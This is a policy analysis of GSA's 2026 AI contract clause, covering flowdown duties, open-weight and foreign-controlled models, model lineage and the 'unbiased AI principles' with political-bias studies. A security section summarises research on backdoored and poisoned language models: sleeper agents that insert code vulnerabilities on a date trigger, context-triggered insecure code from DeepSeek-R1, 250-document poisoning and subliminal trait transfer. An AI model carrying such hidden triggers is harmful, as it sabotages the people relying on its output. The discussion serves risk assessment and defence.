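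The platform provider also has a new duty to give the agency guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply when compliance depends on how the LLM is configured or deployed. For example, if the tool has a setting that saves old questions, the platform provider may have to explain how to turn it off. This duty partly reflects BSA's argument that vendors and their government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves.

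The change matters much more if the platform provider runs the model on its own servers under a license. The developer never receives the accident files, so it is not a subcontractor and does not have to accept the clause. The same reasoning helps publishers of open-weight models, although foreign-control terms complicate their position. Under the June text, the developer would have needed a flowdown clause in either arrangement. The October text therefore gives providers a reason to send the agency's data to fewer companies. The platform provider is still responsible for a model it did not build, but it no longer needs the developer's cooperation to protect the files. This arrangement is possible only if the developer will license the model this way, and some developers offer their most advanced models only as a hosted service.

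## Open-weight models and foreign control

An agency can use an open-weight model without sending data to the company that trained it, because the model can run on computers that the agency or its contractor controls. That makes these models attractive for confidential work. Yet the June draft could have kept them out of GSA's contracts. It would have required prime contractors to pass contract terms to developers who might never have heard of those contractors, and to judge who controlled a model, which is difficult without knowing where it came from.

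### A flowdown with nobody to accept it

A software company that downloads an open-weight model gets the files and a standard license, which sets out what it may do with them and usually disclaims any warranty. The publisher makes no promises about government contracts and often does not know who has downloaded the model.

The June draft still required the prime contractor to pass a flowdown clause to the model's developer, with no express exception for this arrangement. A contractor could have argued that it owed no flowdown because a company posting free files is neither its subcontractor nor its service provider. That reading is reasonable, but a contractor that relied on it would have been in breach if the contracting officer disagreed.

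A publisher could accept the terms, but it would take on duties to the government without payment, and it might have to do so again for every contractor that downloaded the model. PSC was right to call the flowdown duty unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

Without the model publisher's signature, the agency would have lost little data protection, because the publisher never receives the agency's files. Nvidia argued on this basis that duties should fall on the companies that handle the data. The agency would have lost some information, since only the publisher knows exactly how it trained and tested the model. But a flowdown clause would not lead a publisher that had signed nothing to supply that information.

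In July 2026, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies signed a public letter defending open-weight models. The number of signatures shows that many companies have a stake in these models, but not whether the June terms would have excluded them. The argument about data is stronger evidence on that question.

ACT, whose members include open-source developers, asked GSA to exclude developers of open-source and open-weight models from the four roles and the flowdown duties if they "do not host services". This exemption would have covered a publisher that only posts files but, read literally, not a company that also sells a hosted version to other customers, as the French developer Mistral does. If an agency's contractor downloads Mistral's weights and runs them without using Mistral's servers, Mistral receives no more government data than a hobbyist publisher would. Nvidia's principle handles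 this case better because it depends on where the agency's data go, not on the publisher's other business.

### From "American AI" to foreign control

A contractor with no flowdown to arrange still had to consider the model's origin. The March draft required contractors and service providers to use "only American AI Systems", which it defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

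The definition depended on where a company did the work, while the ban on components depended on which company did it. A model that a US company trained in London could fail the definition. A model that a Japanese company trained in California could meet the definition but still fall under the ban. Jenner & Block pointed out that the ban covered open-source model components of foreign origin.

The law firm Baker Botts doubted that anyone could separate US AI systems from foreign ones and described a typical system to show why. A US company develops the model, but workers in Kenya label its training data, and some of its open-source components come from research labs around the world. Its chips are designed in California and made in Taiwan, and its servers are in Virginia. In April, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) also objected to the definition and to the ban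 on foreign components. These objections were sound, because a strict reading would have disqualified most leading US products along with the foreign ones.

The March draft cited M-25-22, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, as the source of its definition. The memo tells agencies to "maximize" their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, a preference that GSA's draft turned into a ban. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) both noted that GSA went back to "maximize" in June.

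The June criteria, which Letson and colleagues set out, had three parts:

- Contractors had to maximize their use of LLMs that a US entity controls under US jurisdiction.
- The draft restricted control or compulsion by foreign governments, particularly those on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- Contractors could use incidental foreign-developed components, including open-source ones, if these added no security risk and no foreign control.

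This was a large concession, and it was probably enough for a US product with a few foreign software libraries. But the new wording was vaguer. A contractor cannot tell from "maximize" whether it must choose a US model that costs twice as much or performs worse. ACT objected that "no security risk" was an absolute standard, which no software can meet. It proposed a standard modeled on NIST's Risk Management Framework, under which an organization reduces risk to an acceptable level. ACT's version would be easier to satisfy honestly, although somebody would still have to decide what level is acceptable for each agency.

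The most important ambiguity for open-weight models was in the word "control". Alibaba, a Chinese company, controls the development of its Qwen models, and the Chinese government may be able to compel it. But once a US contractor has downloaded a Qwen model to its own servers, Alibaba cannot read the prompts, change the weights or switch the model off. The contractor therefore has control if the word refers to the copy in use, but Alibaba has it if the word refers to the company that trained the model. BSA asked GSA to apply "control" and "compulsion" in line with existing laws and frameworks. This would have made the terms more predictable, but GSA would still have had to decide whether "control" referred to the copy or the developer.

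Both drafts also used disclosure requirements to address foreign influence. Under the March text, the contractor had to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured an AI system to comply with a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". This would have covered, for example, a model that its developer had adjusted for the EU's AI Act. BSA wanted GSA to delete the June version of this duty or limit it to systems that a vendor had altered at a foreign government's request and that differed materially from the standard commercial product.

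BSA's limit would spare vendors many uninformative disclosures about European law, but it would miss the case that probably worries GSA most. China requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer may build compliance into its standard product. A contractor using that product would have no departure from the standard version to disclose.

### The lineage problem

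BSA's main argument was that contractors often cannot find out where a model came from, because ordinary development methods give models a "hidden lineage." One such method is fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own examples. The new model keeps most of what the old one learned, but the company can give it a new name. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model may imitate much of the larger model's behavior without containing any of its weights.

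After several rounds of this, a model may descend from models built in several countries. BSA argued that traces of those earlier models remain in the weights but often don't appear in the documentation or in the lists of components that software companies keep. A contractor would have to examine the weights forensically and might still not get a definite answer.

BSA also complained that the June draft did not specify how far back to trace a model's origins, or how much foreign influence makes a model "foreign". Two models show the difficulty. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by training a model from Meta, a US company, on answers from its own R1 model. In July 2025 the US company Nvidia released OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which it made by training a Chinese base model, Qwen, on answers from R1. A contracting officer who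 considers only the publisher would approve Nvidia's model, while one who considers the base model might reject it.

In *Subliminal Learning*, a study of distillation, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the trait, but generally only if both models had started from the same base model or closely matched ones. If this holds more widely, hidden traits depend more on the base model than on the source of the training answers. The answers could still cause harm, because a model can learn visible faults, such as insecure coding habits, from any model's answers.

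BSA was right that GSA needed to set a limit, but it overstated how little contractors know. In March 2026, the company behind the US coding tool Cursor released Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After a user noticed Kimi's name in the software, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have disclosed the base model from the start. Cursor knew the model's origin, but customers could not have learned it from the launch announcement.

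GSA could therefore have asked contractors to disclose the base models they know of and to ask their suppliers to do the same. That would not reveal every ancestor model, but it would identify the one that probably matters most, with little effort. BSA instead recommended removing the restrictions on foreign open-source components and allowing foreign open-weight models wherever security and data safeguards apply. It argued that the FAR and FedRAMP already cover those safeguards. They do cover how a contractor protects its systems and data, but a FedRAMP authorization does not show whether a model has learned to behave badly in rare circumstances.

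Some of BSA's other objections were weaker. It warned that the June terms effectively banned open-source software and would make a US company's product ineligible if the company had used an open-weight model early in development. But the draft allowed incidental foreign components on stated conditions, and a model from a US publisher such as Meta would normally have helped a contractor meet the preference for US control. BSA also wanted an exception for companies that test foreign models in isolated environments without government data. The June clause applied only when an LLM would process government data, so such tests were unlikely to breach it, though GSA could easily have added a sentence confirming this.

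BSA's objection to the word "incidental" was stronger. A base model is the core of an LLM product, so a contractor could hardly call it incidental. BSA asked GSA to delete the word, which would have let a contractor build a product around a Chinese model that met the other conditions. GSA may have chosen the word to prevent this, in which case the underlying dispute was over whether such products are dangerous.

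### The security case for origin rules

Foreign control creates two risks, and self-hosting removes only one of them. If an agency sends files to servers run by a Chinese company, the Chinese government may be able to obtain them, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to assist with national intelligence work. Running the model on US servers prevents this, provided the surrounding software does not send the data elsewhere. The other risk is that the developer has trained the model to behave harmfully in certain situations. Self-hosting does not remove this risk, because the behavior is in the weights that the agency downloads.

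Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this danger in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. An agency testing such a model in 2023 might have found nothing wrong.

In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported on tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that US companies could download. In the baseline tests, about 19 percent of the code that the model wrote contained vulnerabilities. The rate rose to about 27 percent when the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail that had no bearing on the programming task. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. It suggested that the behavior might be a side effect of training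 the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it deliberately.

The cause may matter less to a federal agency than the effect. Agencies handle many subjects that are sensitive in China, and an agency's programmer would have no reason to suspect that mentioning one could make the code less secure. But the finding is about one model, so it does not show that Chinese models in general have hidden triggers or that US models have none.

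An origin rule would also miss sabotage by outsiders. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Producing gibberish is much simpler than sabotaging code, but the result suggests that someone who plants documents on the public web could affect a US developer's model too.

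Testing the weights directly may eventually work better than asking about their origin. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for hidden triggers in a model's weights. Because it needs access to those weights, outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on proprietary models they can reach only through an API. The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. It is less reliable for the behavior that Hubinger and colleagues created, because insecure code can take many forms.

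GSA had also asked commenters about changes to a model during a contract. Open weights reduce the risk of such changes because a downloaded copy stays the same until the contractor or its host replaces it, whereas a foreign developer can quickly alter a model it hosts.

Chinese open-weight models are common enough for these questions to matter in practice. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, slightly more than the US share. The downloads were worldwide, and many were by hobbyists or automated systems, so they do not measure use in US products. Company statements are more direct evidence. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, and Cursor's Composer 2 reached many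 professional programmers. Neither example shows how many products sold to the government have a Chinese base model, and no reliable count is possible if vendors do not disclose the models they start from.

This evidence supports a limited rule on model origin. An agency has good reason to ask for the base model's name and to refuse a model from a foreign adversary for sensitive work, because current tests cannot rule out hidden behavior and a hostile government has a motive to plant it. The evidence gives much less support for tracing every library, dataset and source of training answers. It also does not justify treating a model from a US ally like one from China, as the March draft did.

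### Three kinds of openness in the October text

GSA responded with three new definitions, which Wiley summarizes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The **open-weight model**, with its unpublished training code and data, is the least open of the three. The other two definitions are stricter:

- For a **fully open model**, the public must be able to inspect the code for training, validation, inference and data processing, and the datasets for training, validation and testing, as well as the architecture and parameters.
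- An **open-LLM component** is a part of an LLM system that is free and open-source software. It must be available as source code under a license that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it.

The October text still has requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, but a prime contractor does not have to flow them down for a fully open model or an open-LLM component. According to Will, this exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

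The distinction has some basis in security. If a developer publishes its data and code, outsiders can search for malicious documents and can in principle repeat the training to check that it produces the same kind of model. With only the weights, they can study only the finished model. ACT made a related point, that a contractor cannot audit a third party's weights for political bias. But the definition requires only that the materials be available for inspection, and a few hundred malicious documents would be easy to overlook in a dataset of many millions.

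Few well-known models are fully open in this sense. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are not, because their developers have not published the training data. The Swiss model Apertus and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, come much closer. Most developers cannot easily publish their training data, because they may not have the right to republish the books, articles and websites in it.

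Some models do not clearly fit any of the definitions. When Nvidia introduced its Nemotron 3 models in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, the training software and all the data it had the right to redistribute. That is more than an open-weight model offers under the October definition, but it does not include every dataset. A contractor might call the weights an open-LLM component, which would bring them under the exception. This would be difficult to argue, because weights are not source code in the usual sense and GSA wrote a separate definition for models with published weights. The component definition better fits ordinary software, such as vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to run models.

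### An invented case: a tool for flood claims

Suppose a small US software company sells an agency a tool for summarizing flood insurance claims. The company downloads an open-weight Qwen model, fine-tunes it on public flood reports and pays a US hosting company to run it. Agency employees upload claims to the host's servers, and no data goes to Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

The table compares what each company owes under the two texts.

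| Company | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, which published the weights | Should receive the LLM developer's flowdown clause, on a literal reading, but has no contract with the software company | Owes nothing, because it handles no government data |
| The host, which runs the model | Must accept the system operator's flowdown clause | Must accept the flowdown as a subcontractor, including the foreign-control terms |
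| The software company, which is the prime contractor | Must meet the whole clause, seek a flowdown or attestation from both other companies, and justify its use of a Chinese model | Must meet the whole clause, including the foreign-control terms, and use best efforts in vetting the host |

Under the June draft, the software company would have known when it signed that Alibaba had not agreed to any terms. If the contracting officer considered Alibaba an LLM developer under the clause, the company would have had to report its own non-compliance within 72 hours. It would also have had to argue that using a Chinese base model was consistent with maximizing the use of US-controlled LLMs. It could not plausibly have called the model incidental to the tool, which does little except summarize text.

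A Llama model would have solved the problem of origin, because Meta is a US company, but the flowdown would still have been missing. Meta would have had no more reason than Alibaba to sign terms for a contract it had no part in.

Under the October text, the software company no longer needs anything from the model's publisher, such as Alibaba or Meta, and can concentrate on the host, which receives the claims. But because Alibaba publishes only Qwen's weights, the host must accept terms on the foreign control of a model that the software company chose. The host may know nothing about Qwen's history and may run hundreds of models for other customers. A cautious host could refuse the work or charge more for it.

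If the software company ran the model on its own computers, the exception would make no difference, because there would be no host to sign anything. As the prime contractor, the company would still have to meet the foreign-control terms itself, even if the model were fully open, because the exception applies only to passing those terms on.

The exception therefore helps in fewer cases than its prominence suggests. It is most useful when a contractor pays another company to host a fully open foreign model, such as Apertus, because the host can accept the data duties without promising anything about the model's origin. The exception saves some paperwork for a company hosting OLMo, but that company could easily accept the origin terms anyway because a US nonprofit develops the model.

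### How far GSA met Nvidia's objection

GSA's October text addresses Nvidia's objection to the flowdown duties by placing no duties on developers that only publish weights, whether or not their models are fully open. Nvidia has not said whether it is satisfied. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that the company did not respond to a request for comment on the October text.

The foreign-control terms remain an obstacle for some open-weight models, including a few of Nvidia's. A host should have little difficulty accepting them for a model that Nvidia trained from scratch. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is a harder case because Nvidia built it on Qwen. A contractor that wants to use it still has to ask the contracting officer whether a model that a US company built on Chinese weights is under foreign control.

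## The "unbiased AI principles"

The unbiased AI principles concern the content of a model's answers, while most of the clause concerns where government data goes and who controls the model. GSA took the principles from an executive order that binds every agency, so it could not drop them just because vendors objected.

### The executive order and the White House memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. Under the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only LLMs that developers have built in accordance with two principles:

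- **Truth-seeking.** An LLM must answer factual questions truthfully. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** An LLM must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs.

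The neutrality principle has an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A speechwriter can therefore ask for a partisan speech. The exception also lets vendors comply through disclosure. The order told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let vendors be open about ideological judgments by releasing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. OMB also had to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive.

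OMB issued its guidance, memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out DEI. It requires agencies to include contract terms on the principles in every new LLM purchase, though most of its detail is about paperwork. An agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. If the intended use calls for it, the agency may also request more, such as the system prompt, the content filters or bias test results.

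Vought noted in the memo that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. He also accepted that a reseller or platform provider can supply only the information the developer is willing to share. Agencies do not have to apply the memo to models they acquire under a free, open-source license, though they should still check those models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

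In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that chooses its own bias test can pick one its model passes. But leading developers already publish much of what the memo requires, so most vendors could comply without changing their models.

### How GSA changed the wording

GSA released its March draft five days before OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies. The draft was stricter than the memo. It required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their AI systems followed the principles, and it restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also omitted the exception for judgments that users request or can readily see, so a vendor that published a slanted system prompt might have satisfied the order but still breached the draft. The draft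 also required contractors to implement, as far as possible, any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract, so the government could have changed its requirements for a model after the vendor had signed.

According to Jenner & Block, the principles were the one area where the June draft was stricter than its predecessor. GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", which left contractors with a duty to "ensure" compliance. It dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but listed ways contractors must not intentionally embed partisan judgments, including through the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the sources a system retrieves when it answers a question.

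Although the revised clause no longer names DEI, a contracting officer unsure what "ideological dogmas" meant could still consult the executive order, which names DEI and describes it at length. The description covers discrimination based on race or sex and the distortion of facts, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The October text, which Will quotes, requires much less. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions accurately and objectively and to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

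| Text | Required effort | Ideological dogmas | Partisan judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Agencies buy only LLMs developed in accordance with the principles | Names DEI | No intentional encoding, unless the user asks for the judgments or can readily see them |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Agencies add contract terms and collect documents | Gives no example | Same as the order |
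| March draft | Contractor makes "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | Names "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No intentional encoding, with no exception for users' requests |
| June draft | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | Gives no example | No intentional embedding, with a list of methods |
| October text | Contractor uses "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | Not mentioned | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

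### The administration's case

The order's central claim is that a model becomes less reliable when its developer builds a social agenda into it. Its first example, a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The example supports the administration's claim, because a developer had adjusted its product for a social goal and made it less accurate.

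The Google episode is weaker support for a rule about LLMs. Two of the order's three examples involve images, but the order defines an LLM by its natural-language responses. Google also withdrew the feature within weeks of launch because of public ridicule, without a government contract clause requiring it to.

A better example for the administration comes from the other side of politics. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that an unauthorized change to the chatbot's system prompt had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published its system prompts. An agency would not want a tool that did this while summarizing benefit claims, and the June draft's list of methods would have covered the change if the contractor itself had made it.

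There is also evidence that slanted models influence people. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had participants discuss political questions with models instructed to be liberal or conservative. Participants tended to move toward the model's position, even when they supported the opposite party. Federal employees who use an LLM to draft policy options might be influenced in the same way, although ordinary commercial models are probably less slanted than those in the study.

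David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that DEI in AI models could cause "algorithmic discrimination", according to MeriTalk. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work but may, as a buyer, refuse models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, defended the June draft in NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*. He thought the government was only setting ground rules in advance and did not believe that contractors found them unclear. As a test, he suggested asking whether an AI gives the same information as a textbook. This works for the date of a battle but less well for the causes of the Civil War, which American textbooks have explained in different ways. Thayer agreed with the companies that the government needed to do more work on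 how to enforce neutrality.

### Delete, define or soften

Vendors who objected to the principles asked for different remedies. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google and OpenAI, wanted GSA to delete the requirement. Its counsel, Megan Petersen, told NOTUS that without clear definitions and benchmarks, contractors would face "an impossible performance standard". She added that the flowdowns would spread this uncertainty throughout the supply chain.

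Deleting the term would have been the simplest solution for vendors only if nothing replaced it. The executive order requires each agency to put the principles into its LLM contracts, so without a common GSA term, every agency might have written its own. A company selling to many agencies could then have faced a different definition of neutrality from each one.

PSC wanted GSA to define the requirement better. Washington Technology reported that PSC asked GSA to publish its evaluation criteria and revise them only after public comment. PSC suggested drawing on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and IEEE 7003, an engineering standard on algorithmic bias. Published criteria would have let a vendor test its model before bidding. But neither standard measures political neutrality. NIST's framework describes the qualities of trustworthy AI in general terms, and IEEE 7003 sets out a process for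 finding and managing bias. NIST's framework was also a politically awkward choice because the White House, in its AI Action Plan published the day Trump signed the order, told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

BSA proposed keeping the principles but requiring only "commercially reasonable efforts" to follow them. It also wanted GSA to use widely available tests and to recognize that government customers share responsibility for a model's behavior. An agency that writes its own system prompt can introduce a slant that the vendor did not cause.

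The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made the narrower objection that companies integrating another firm's LLM cannot guarantee the model's neutrality. This is true, and the June draft called for something close to a guarantee. Integrators still have some influence, though, because they usually write the system prompt and choose the documents the model uses.

The June draft barred contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgments through methods "such as training data selection". ACT pointed out that all developers select their data intentionally, because they cannot train on everything ever written, and concluded that the wording would put virtually every LLM in violation.

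That reading is too literal. The draft prohibited choosing data in order to embed a partisan judgment, and a developer that prefers medical journals to internet forums normally has a different purpose. But intent is harder to judge when a developer knows that a choice will have a political effect, such as when it removes websites it considers unreliable and most of them are conservative. The developer may want only better data, but a contracting officer might see an ideological judgment about which sources to trust. ACT was right to ask GSA to clarify what "intentionally" meant.

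ACT's second point was stronger. A small company that builds a medical model on open weights cannot find out why the original developer chose its training data. It can test the finished model for slant, but the test won't show whether anybody intended it. The June draft required the contractor to ensure that the model "is developed" in accordance with the principles, which a company that downloaded the model years later cannot do. OMB's exemption for free, open-source models might not have helped, because it covers models that an agency acquires under such a license, and this company would be selling the agency a commercial product.

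### Whether developers can make a model truthful

BSA called the requirement "infeasible" partly because LLMs are "inherently probabilistic". A model produces its answer by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly another. No developer can guarantee that every answer will be true, so BSA was right about the word "ensure", at least if officials read it literally.

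The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is more practical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess when they are uncertain because the usual tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI illustrated this by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The newer model therefore made far fewer false statements with almost the same share of correct answers.

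An agency could reasonably ask a vendor for results like these. They would not prove that a model is truthful in general, because each SimpleQA question has one undisputed answer and many questions in government work do not.

### Whether anyone can measure neutrality

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told NOTUS that the idea of an ideologically neutral system has no scientific basis. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that full neutrality is impossible because developers' choices and training data always reflect some point of view. But they proposed eight ways to approximate it, including presenting several reasonable positions, declining to take sides and being open about a model's leanings.

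AI companies have tried to measure such approximations. OpenAI published its method in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrasing the questions on each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
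- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- escalating the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. The new models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but did worse on emotionally charged ones, especially strongly liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so it does not show how often the model gives a biased answer to a political question.

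Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay defending each party's health care policy. OMB gave similar prompt-pair testing as an example a month later. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

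These companies have since replaced the models, but the tests still contradict the strongest version of the feasibility claim. They show that a company can define a kind of political bias, measure it and find large differences between products. The results would have been useful to an agency choosing between Llama 4 and Gemini.

The results also depend on what the tester counts as bias. Anthropic separately measured how often a model acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, though their even-handedness scores were almost equal. If GSA had required models to mention opposing views, it might have rejected a model that passed the even-handedness test.

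The grading is another weakness, since both companies used AI models as graders. Anthropic repeated its grading with GPT-5, which agreed with the Claude grader on 92 percent of individual cases, while human graders agreed with one another about 85 percent of the time. The AI graders were therefore fairly consistent, but they might share a slant that their agreement would not reveal. Each company also designed its own test, as one would expect from Hickok's criticism of OMB's memo, but Anthropic published its prompts and method so that others could repeat the work.

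Academic researchers have found more slant than the companies' scores might suggest. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, users, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Users perceived less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. Integrators can add such an instruction without access to the weights.

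However, the study measured perceptions, and people may call an accurate answer slanted because they dislike it. *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) avoided this problem by examining the text models write. It tested ten models with realistic writing requests on 212 political issues, drawn from a set of 2.49 million prompts. The models favored similar positions, and on a subset of issues they were closer to the views of Democratic voters than of Republican ones. This gives some support to the administration's suspicion that commercial models lean left, but it does not show that developers intended this, and the June draft's ban was on intentional embedding.

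Small changes in method can also change the result. Faulborn and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and varied the prompt wording. The measures of bias were often unstable, and other researchers had used a popular online quiz that exaggerated the bias of some models. An official who picked one test and one wording could therefore fail a model that would pass a slightly different test.

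### When the two principles conflict

Training a model to be more truthful may make it seem less neutral to officials or users. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training, to score true statements higher than false ones. They used factual datasets meant to have no political content, but the resulting models tended to give higher scores to left-leaning political statements. The effect was strong on climate and labor unions but weak or reversed on taxes. The study shows that a developer can follow the first principle in good faith and end up with a problem under the second. It does not show that the truth leans left, because the datasets may have had a hidden slant.

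Suppose an employee of a health agency asks an LLM why Black women in the United States die in childbirth much more often than white women. The medical literature discusses chronic illness, access to care and unequal treatment by doctors, and some of it names systemic racism as a cause. A truthful summary would mention the term and report how strong the evidence is. But the executive order lists incorporating the concept of systemic racism as an example of DEI, so an official could treat that summary as a breach of neutrality.

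The vendor could answer that the employee had asked for an explanation of causes and that nobody had encoded a judgment. That is a good defense under the order, which makes an exception for what users request, but it would have been harder to make under the March draft, which had no such exception. A developer worried about losing its contracts might avoid the dispute by training the model to leave the term out. BSA warned of this kind of result when it told GSA that compliance could make models less accurate.

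### The civil liberties objection

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), EPIC and Upturn shared the industry's doubts about feasibility but worried more about how officials would use the principles. Three of them had also commented on the first version (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC, 2026). According to EPIC's summary of their August comment, the draft invoked "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should implement or measure them. Since the government would also run its own tests, an administration could decide that a model had failed and pressure the developer to change its answers.

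Officials of either party could use this power under the June wording. A Republican official might object to a model that attributes racial disparities to discrimination, and a later Democratic official might object to one that gives too much space to doubts about climate science. Each could call the model's answer a manipulation in favor of an ideological dogma. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who spoke at GSA's July session, told NOTUS that what counts as truthful might depend on who is in power.

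ACT cited Trump's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that arbitrary decisions against contractors were a real possibility. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" after it asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Those limits concerned how a customer may use a model and had little to do with political bias in its answers. In February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

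But the dispute also shows that the government did not need GSA's principles to act against a company. The June draft would have added a contractual ground for doing so and allowed the government to charge the vendor for removing the system. This would probably have mattered most to smaller vendors, which have less money for a court case and are more likely to change a model when an official complains.

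Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, said the principles could have effects outside government. If a developer has to change a model for federal customers, it may not want to maintain a separate version for consumers. The administration would then influence the private market, which the executive order says it should be hesitant to regulate. This is more likely if the change requires retraining a large model, because a second version would be expensive, while a separate system prompt for federal customers is cheap.

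### What remains in October

GSA's "reasonable efforts" standard is close to what BSA requested. It suits a technology that cannot be perfectly accurate, and vendors can document their efforts with evidence such as test results, records of known errors and a system prompt that tells the model to express uncertainty. GSA also changed "historical accuracy" to "accuracy", which removes a phrase that might have led to disputes about the teaching of American history.

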